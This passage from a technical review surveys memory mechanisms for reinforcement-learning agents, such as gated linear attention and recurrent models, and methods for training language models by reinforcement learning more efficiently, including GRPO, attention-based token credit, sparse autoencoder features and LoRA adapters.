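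The transformer eventually takes over choosing the actions, so its attention map belongs to the network that acts. But the agent must then run a transformer at every step, which Actor-Learner Distillation was designed to avoid. The image task used a history of only three steps, so it is weak evidence of how the method would cope with a long memory. Zelezetsky and colleagues also have to decide by hand when the transformer should take over.

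### Attention with a fixed-size memory

A third approach changes attention itself so that the cost of a step no longer grows with the length of the history. Linear attention, introduced in 2020, drops the exponential in the softmax and scores a past token by the plain product of its key and the query, after a function φ has made both positive. The network can then add everything up as it goes along:

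C_t = C_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

s_t = s_{t−1} + k_t

output = C_t q_t / (s_tᵀ q_t).

The matrix C stores a running sum of the values, each multiplied by its key, and s stores the sum of the keys. Both stay the same size over time, so every step takes the same amount of computation.

This saving makes it harder to retrieve a single item. Suppose the clue in a maze has a value of 1 and the key (1, 0), and each of 100 corridor cells has a value of 0 and the key (0.1, 1). With the query (1, 0), the clue scores 1 and each corridor cell scores 0.1. The output is 1/(1 + 100 × 0.1) = 0.09, so the clue gets only 9% of the attention. Multiplying the query by ten doesn't change this, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. With a softmax, the scaled query's scores of 10 and 1 would give the clue 99% of the attention.

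Pramanik, Elelimy and colleagues (2023), in *AGaLiTe*, add gates that let the network forget old content and ignore unimportant tokens:

C_t = ((1 − β_t)(1 − γ_t)ᵀ) ⊙ C_{t−1} + (β_t ⊙ v_t)(γ_t ⊙ k_t)ᵀ

s_t = (1 − γ_t) ⊙ s_{t−1} + γ_t ⊙ k_t.

The network calculates the gates β and γ, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, from the current token. If both stay at 0.01 throughout a 200-step corridor, the clue's entry in C shrinks to 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 2% of its original value. At 0.001, 67% remains. The network can learn to close the gates in the corridor, but it has to select what to keep when the information arrives, whereas softmax attention can select it later, when it is clear what the agent needs.

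The more efficient version, the Approximate Gated Linear Transformer (AGaLiTe), replaces the matrix C with r + 1 pairs of vectors, which hold running sums of values and keys. To match values with their keys, it multiplies each step's contribution by cosines of the step number. These cosines repeat every r steps, so values and keys from steps that are r apart can get mixed up.

Most of Pramanik and colleagues' agents used r = 1, which makes every cosine equal to 1. The keys and queries then cancel out of the published equations, leaving only a gated running average of the values. But they report that the choice of φ, which affects only the part that cancels, changed the results in their T-Maze, so their code probably differs from the equations.

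### Speed and scores of AGaLiTe

In T-Mazes with corridors of 120 to 200 steps, AGaLiTe did as well as a GTrXL that stored the past 256 steps. A GTrXL that stored only 128 steps failed in corridors longer than 120, although its four layers could in principle have relayed the clue further. AGaLiTe also did better than GTrXL agents with a 128-step memory in Craftax, a survival game, and in Mystery Path, where the agent has to remember an invisible route. It did more than 37% better in Mystery Path, but episodes there can last 512 steps, so a GTrXL with a longer memory might have closed some of the gap.

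The last test was Memory Maze, a three-dimensional maze with coloured objects that the agent has to find repeatedly. (The apple maze used to test the GTrXL in 2019 has the same name but is a different maze.) Both networks had 22 million parameters.

| Measure in Memory Maze | GTrXL, 256-step memory | AGaLiTe |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | similar | similar |
| Early learning | faster | slower |
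| Frames per second | 374 | 536 |
| Memory use | baseline | 52% less |

A single AGaLiTe attention head needs about 125 times fewer operations, but the whole agent processed only 43% more frames per second, presumably because the rest of the network and the game also take time. The abstract reports that inference needs at least 40% fewer resources, but the time per frame fell by 30%.

The similar final rewards do not show that AGaLiTe remembers as well as a GTrXL. In a slightly smaller maze, a GTrXL with a 64-step memory reached about the same final reward as one with a 256-step memory. Pramanik and colleagues suspect that none of the agents learned to use a long memory in this environment.

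Gated linear attention is also harder to interpret than softmax attention. An analyst could record all the past keys and gates and work out how much each step contributed to the output. But β gives each element of the value vector its own rate of forgetting, so a head with 64-element values would need 64 maps where a softmax head needs one. AGaLiTe's approximation can also mix one step's key with another step's value, so its memory does not divide neatly into contributions from separate steps.

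### Recurrent networks at a larger scale

Newer recurrent networks drop softmax attention. In *A Large Recurrent Action Model*, Schmied, Adler and colleagues (2024) compared a Decision Transformer with two of these networks, xLSTM and Mamba, on 432 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robot arms. They trained each network at four sizes, from 16 million to 206 million parameters, on 894 million recorded steps. On average, the recurrent networks scored higher than the transformer at every size. At the largest size, xLSTM led in three of the six task groups and was about level with the others in the rest.

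These networks learned offline, like the Decision LSTM before them, so the results do not show how they would learn from rewards they collected themselves. Schmied and colleagues leave online fine-tuning to future work. They also trained the networks with a history of only 50 steps, so the higher scores are not evidence of better long-term memory.

The difference in time and memory use is easier to establish. Robots such as drones often need a new command every 1 to 10 milliseconds. Schmied and colleagues measured the time per action in an Atari game with histories of up to 25,600 steps. The recurrent networks took the same time regardless of history length, while the transformer slowed down as the history grew and eventually ran out of memory.

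The largest transformer has 10 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and three tokens per step. By a rough calculation, storing its keys and values for 25,600 steps takes about 2 billion numbers, or 4 gigabytes at two bytes each. Running sixteen games at once would need 63 gigabytes, but the graphics processor had 40.

The advantage can disappear with short histories. Mamba was slower than the transformer when playing a single game, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to software that could not optimise Mamba. They did not test the models on a real robot or a small onboard processor, where speed would matter most.

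They also recommend transformers for tasks that require exact recall, such as remembering a sign or a location. An analyst without a transformer has no attention map either. Schmied and colleagues instead plotted the networks' internal vectors and found that those for tasks from the same group lie close together, more clearly in xLSTM than in the transformer. Such a plot shows that the network distinguishes kinds of task, but not which earlier moment influenced an action.

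*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a theoretical argument for recurrent memory by constructing linear recurrent filters that provably track a changing hidden state when the environment is nearly deterministic. This result is compatible with transformers' advantage in exact recall, because tracking a state differs from retrieving a particular observation.

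### A short attention window beside a linear memory

*Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) tests recall directly with a task in which the agent sees a colour, spends a long time collecting apples and then has to remember the colour. A transformer that could attend to all 780 steps did better than DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. A hybrid that combined a linear memory with softmax attention over 64 steps closed most of the gap.

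The hybrid had three layers, so attention alone could relay information across fewer than 200 steps. If the agent saw the colour near the start of a 780-step episode, the linear memory must have carried it for most of the episode. A map of the hybrid's softmax attention would cover only the recent steps, so it could leave out the colour that decides the agent's choice.

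## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

The GPT-2 agents that controlled walking robots no longer produced text, but for most language models trained by reinforcement learning, the text is the action. These models are far larger than the other agents, so training them takes a lot of computation. Researchers have again used attention maps to find a possible way to make training more efficient.

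### Text as actions

Each token the model writes is an action, and everything written so far is the state. To click a link or run code, the model needs a program that passes its words to a tool and returns the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. For mathematics, the model needs no tools. It writes out a solution, and a checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct.

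A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times. It then compares each attempt's reward r with the others:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

A takes the place of G − b in the policy gradient. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, every token in a correct attempt has A = 1.73 and every token in a wrong one has A = −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

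Generating the attempts often takes longer than learning from them. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 successive passes through the network, while learning from it takes only one. Generation is slower because the model writes one token at a time, even though Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) calculates that a training pass takes three times as much arithmetic as a pass that only produces outputs. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov avoided the same delay by letting a small LSTM act. Language-model training usually uses separate copies of the full model for generating and learning, and has to send the new weights to the generating copy after every update.

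### Attention to the goal on a graph

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reduces planning to finding a path through a graph of 100 nodes. A transformer with one layer and one attention head received a start node and a target node and had to write out the nodes between them. It first learned from random walks that covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of start and target nodes. It was then trained with either a policy gradient or Q-learning, in which the network's score for each next node is an estimate of the return.

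During supervised training, the average attention weight on the target node quickly peaked and then declined, though it remained the largest. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting. With the policy gradient, the weight rose throughout training. With Q-learning, it rose to more than 95%. (For the other two methods, the paper shows heatmaps without stating final values.)

Attending to the target makes sense here because the residual connection already supplies the current node. In a simplified network whose attention always stays on the target, Q-learning settles on the score

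score of node k = A(current, k) + R(target, k) − 1.

A is 1 if a connection leads from the current node to k, and R is 1 if the target can be reached from k. A neighbour from which the target can be reached scores 1, any other neighbour scores 0, and a node that is neither connected nor able to reach the target scores −1. When Wang and colleagues fixed a network's attention on the target and trained it further, the scores of the valid next nodes became the highest, so attention to the target is enough to learn which moves are valid. They did not test whether redirecting the attention of the freely trained networks made those networks' paths worse.

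The maps also don't show the main difference between the two methods. Attention to the target rose in both, but the policy gradient agent ended up with a single path for each pair of nodes, while the Q-learning agent kept several. The 95% figure depends on a reward that penalised every step between unconnected nodes. When Q-learning received a reward only for a complete valid path, its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

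Wang and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training to exploration. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no penalty for moving away from the original model, their policy gradient is the same as supervised training on the correct paths that the model has just generated, which is filtered behaviour cloning with fresh data. The attention maps describe the trained network but do not make training more efficient. Q-learning learned about as well from paths generated by the original model as from its own new ones. If that held for large models, training could be made more efficient by reusing old attempts instead of generating more.

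### Tracking features through training

In feature studies, researchers examine what the network's internal vectors contain. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call each direction a feature and try to name it from the tokens on which it is active.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used this method to follow Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics. They trained one autoencoder on vectors from all 13 saved versions of the model and then froze it, because if each version had its own autoencoder, feature 500 in one would not correspond to feature 500 in the next. The autoencoder describes each vector of 1,536 numbers with 32 of its 12,288 features.

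Most of the change was in about ten features, and it was largest near the output. The largest change in a feature's average activity was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, the last layer. The features that strengthened responded mainly to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. The features that weakened responded to the objects and units in a problem, or to connecting phrases. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

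To find out whether these features affect the answers, Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened ones to the original model's vectors in layer 27. They graded the answers with and without regard to the format that the reward required:

| Model | Correct, in the required format | Correct, in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
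| Original with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The percentages fit a test of 120 problems, so the first column corresponds to 6, 23 and 21 correct answers. According to the abstract, adding the features recovers around 80% of the gain, but in this table it recovers slightly more than 100%. Most of the gain comes from formatting. In one example, the original model reached the correct answer, 7, but did not put it between the required tags.

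Training for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate had a larger effect, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. Yet activating the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added. The trained model keeps these features active while it writes, and increasing their activation by a fixed amount apparently cannot reproduce this.

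The autoencoder leaves 52% to 54% of the variation in the vectors unexplained, so reinforcement learning may also have changed things that the features do not capture. The removal experiments gave clear results only for the smallest of three model sizes.

Adding features cannot replace training, because Du and colleagues needed the trained versions to find out which features to add. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt is an alternative that takes less compute. On GSM8K, this raised the original model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the examples raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after training.

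### A web agent that invents page elements

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied an agent in a more realistic setting. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tasks on live websites, along with a list of the actions available on each page. In 32.6% of its 2,071 actions, the agent chose something that was not on the list. For instance, when asked to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list. The study does not compare the finished model with an earlier version, so it cannot show whether reinforcement learning caused this behavior.

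A linear probe could often predict, before the agent wrote its first token, that its action would name a page element that doesn't exist. Given one invented and one valid action, the probe would score the invented one higher 80% of the time. Aghzal and colleagues then trained a probe at the point where the agent begins to name the page element, and shifted the network's values along that probe's direction. This corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Applying this shift to every action would lower the share of invented elements from about 33% to 10%. A corrected action names an element that exists on the page, but it may not be the action the task requires.

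This repair is useful, but it does not explain why the agent invents elements. When the experimenters changed the list of actions from a data format called JSON to a numbered list, the probe and the correction both lost much of their effect, so the direction partly depends on the prompt's layout. Their best intervention on specific components tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved that of three feed-forward layers, but it corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. A ready-made sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text yielded no features clearly connected to the problem.

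Activation patching confirmed that the list of actions influences the agent's choice, but could not show which part of the list matters. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element and could copy it from its history, so corrupting the list made little difference. Web pages also have no equivalent of Jenner and colleagues' paired chess positions. When the chosen action was removed from the list, the agent invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs were on different pages with different histories.

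### Giving credit according to attention

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, including filler such as "by the way". *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong et al., 2025) uses attention maps to give some tokens more credit. The method sorts the attention heads by how far back they attend on average, then calculates two measures. The first uses the 30% of heads with the shortest reach. It averages the distance from each token to the earlier tokens it attends to, weighted by attention, and counts any distance above 10 as 10. For example, a token that gives a weight of 0.5 to the previous token, 0.3 to the one before that and 0.2 to one 40 places back scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.1. The second uses the 30% of heads with the longest reach and measures how much attention each token receives from tokens 10 to 100 places later.

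In mathematical answers, the first measure tends to jump at the start of a new phrase. The jump often coincides with, or comes just before, a token that later tokens attend to. Li and colleagues interpret this as a rhythm in which the model prepares a step and then writes the token that anchors it.

The experimenters tested the anchors on 70 problems by replacing a token with other likely candidates and letting the model continue. After changes to high-attention tokens, the new continuation shared 53% of its content words with the original, compared with 63% for low-attention tokens. So the measure finds influential tokens. But the experimenters changed the tokens, not the attention weights, and a wrong number would disrupt a calculation whether or not later tokens relied on these particular heads.

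During training, Li and colleagues multiply the credit of selected tokens by 1.5, in both correct and wrong answers. Their best version selects the 40% of tokens that receive the most attention from later tokens, and shares some of the bonus with the tokens that introduce them. They compared it with two alternatives: giving the same bonus to random tokens, and giving it to the tokens where the model was most uncertain. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model has to combine four numbers to reach a target number.

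| Tokens with extra credit | Countdown, 4-billion-parameter model | Average of five mathematics tests, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 39.4% |
| Random | 55.0% | 39.6% |
| Most uncertain | 57.7% | 40.1% |
| Chosen by attention | 63.1% | 43.2% |

The controls make this one of the better cases for using attention maps. Choosing tokens by attention worked better than choosing them at random, and giving the bonus to the lowest-ranked 40% of tokens lowered the mathematics average to 32.5%. Giving every token a bonus brought the average only to 39.8%, so larger updates alone do not explain the gain.

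The gain on the mathematics tests depends heavily on the share of tokens selected. It is 3.8 points at 40%, but only 0.8 to 1.3 points at 20%, 60% or 80%. Li and colleagues explain that selecting too few or too many tokens dilutes the signal. Such a narrow peak could also mean that 40% happens to suit these five tests. Li and colleagues do not claim that the maps fully explain the model's reasoning. The method requires only that attention point to tokens where extra credit helps.

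The method adds a little computation to each training step but gives higher accuracy after the same 500 or 600 steps. Fast attention software avoids storing the full table of attention weights, which has 67 million entries for one head and 8,192 tokens. Li and colleagues therefore keep a third copy of the model, run each finished answer through it once, and record the weights in five layers. This adds one pass to the hundreds or thousands needed to write the answer, but the copy takes up memory. The learning curves also rise faster, so a user could stop training earlier, but the paper does not report how many hours this would save.

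### How many weights change

Two other shortcuts rely on the weights rather than on attention. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training and found that only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed, across seven algorithms and ten models. The changed weights were spread across nearly all the weight matrices, and runs with different random seeds or data changed many of the same weights.

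Later work traced much of this to rounding. Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that stores only seven binary digits of a number's fraction. Near 0.01, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a typical update of 0.000001 usually disappears when the software rounds the weight. Training software commonly keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which the small updates add up, but it may take 30 such updates in the same direction before the rounded value changes.

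*AuroraRL* (2026) reports that only 1.27% of the weights that changed in the 32-bit copy during one training step still differed after rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) concludes that the sparsity comes from the conversion to lower precision, not from the update itself. It reports that fewer than 1% of the weights changed visibly per training step in BF16, compared with 2.4% in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer precision, and 0.07% in an 8-bit format.

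These figures describe single steps, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared the start of training with the end. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeated the longer comparison with a measure designed for BF16. Between 36% and 92% of the weights stayed the same under reinforcement learning, but typically only 0.6% to 18.8% did under supervised training. Reinforcement learning does change fewer weights, but it can change as many as 64% of them, which is not a small subnetwork.

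Mukherjee and colleagues' finding describes the result of training and saves nothing by itself, since an ordinary update still calculates a change for every weight. Rounding makes the saving possible, because after each update the learner can send the generating copies only the weights whose rounded values have changed, and the copies still end up with exactly the same model. *SparseRL-Sync* reports about 100 times less communication. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a full transfer is 16 gigabytes, while sending 1% of the values takes 0.16 gigabytes, plus a list of their positions.

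This advantage remains when small updates accumulate in the 32-bit copy. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), more than 99.4% of the rounded weights stayed the same at each step with such a copy. The reduced communication matters most when the learner and the generating machines are far apart, but it does not make generation faster.

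### Training a small adapter

Thinking Machines Lab tested how small the trainable correction can be in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method LaMo used to turn GPT-2 into a robot controller. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 1, the adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training only this adapter worked as well as training the whole model, within the noise of the results. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times higher than for full training, so comparing the two at the same rate could make LoRA look worse than it is.

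Thinking Machines Lab had expected this because policy gradient methods get so little information from each attempt. If each attempt yields one bit, correct or incorrect, then 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems yield 320,000 bits, far fewer than the adapter's 3 million parameters. The estimate applies to methods with one reward per attempt. An agent that also learned to predict its environment could absorb much more information. LoRA falls behind in supervised training on large datasets, which contain more information than a small adapter can hold.

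For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full training takes 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the learning signal back and N² to calculate the change in the weights. LoRA replaces the last part with much smaller products, for a total of

2N² + 6NR,

where R is the rank. With N = 4,096 and R = 1, this is 66.7% of the full cost. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results, describes LoRA as using about 67% of the compute. But the figure covers only the training passes and omits the attention computation, which can be large for long texts. If generation took 70% of the time and updates 30%, saving a third of the update would shorten training by only 10%.

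The savings in memory and communication may be larger. Full training stores gradients and other running values for every weight, and Thinking Machines Lab estimates that it usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the model. LoRA needs only slightly more processors than running the model. The rank-1 adapter takes up about 6 megabytes at two bytes per number, much less than even a sparse update of the full model. *Tina* reports that training 1.5-billion-parameter models with LoRA improved reasoning performance by more than 20% at a tiny fraction of the usual cost.

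Different changes to the weights can produce equally good behaviour, so the success of rank-1 adapters is compatible with another result from Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that the weight changes in full training are nearly full-rank. A rank-1 correction can change every number in a matrix, but all its rows are multiples of one another. Full training changes fewer numbers, without such a simple pattern. The form of the change is therefore a poor guide to what the model has learned.

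The adapter's placement matters more. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers alone, even with about the same number of parameters, and adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones did not improve results further. The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Comparing only the attention maps before and after training could therefore miss much of what an adapter changed.
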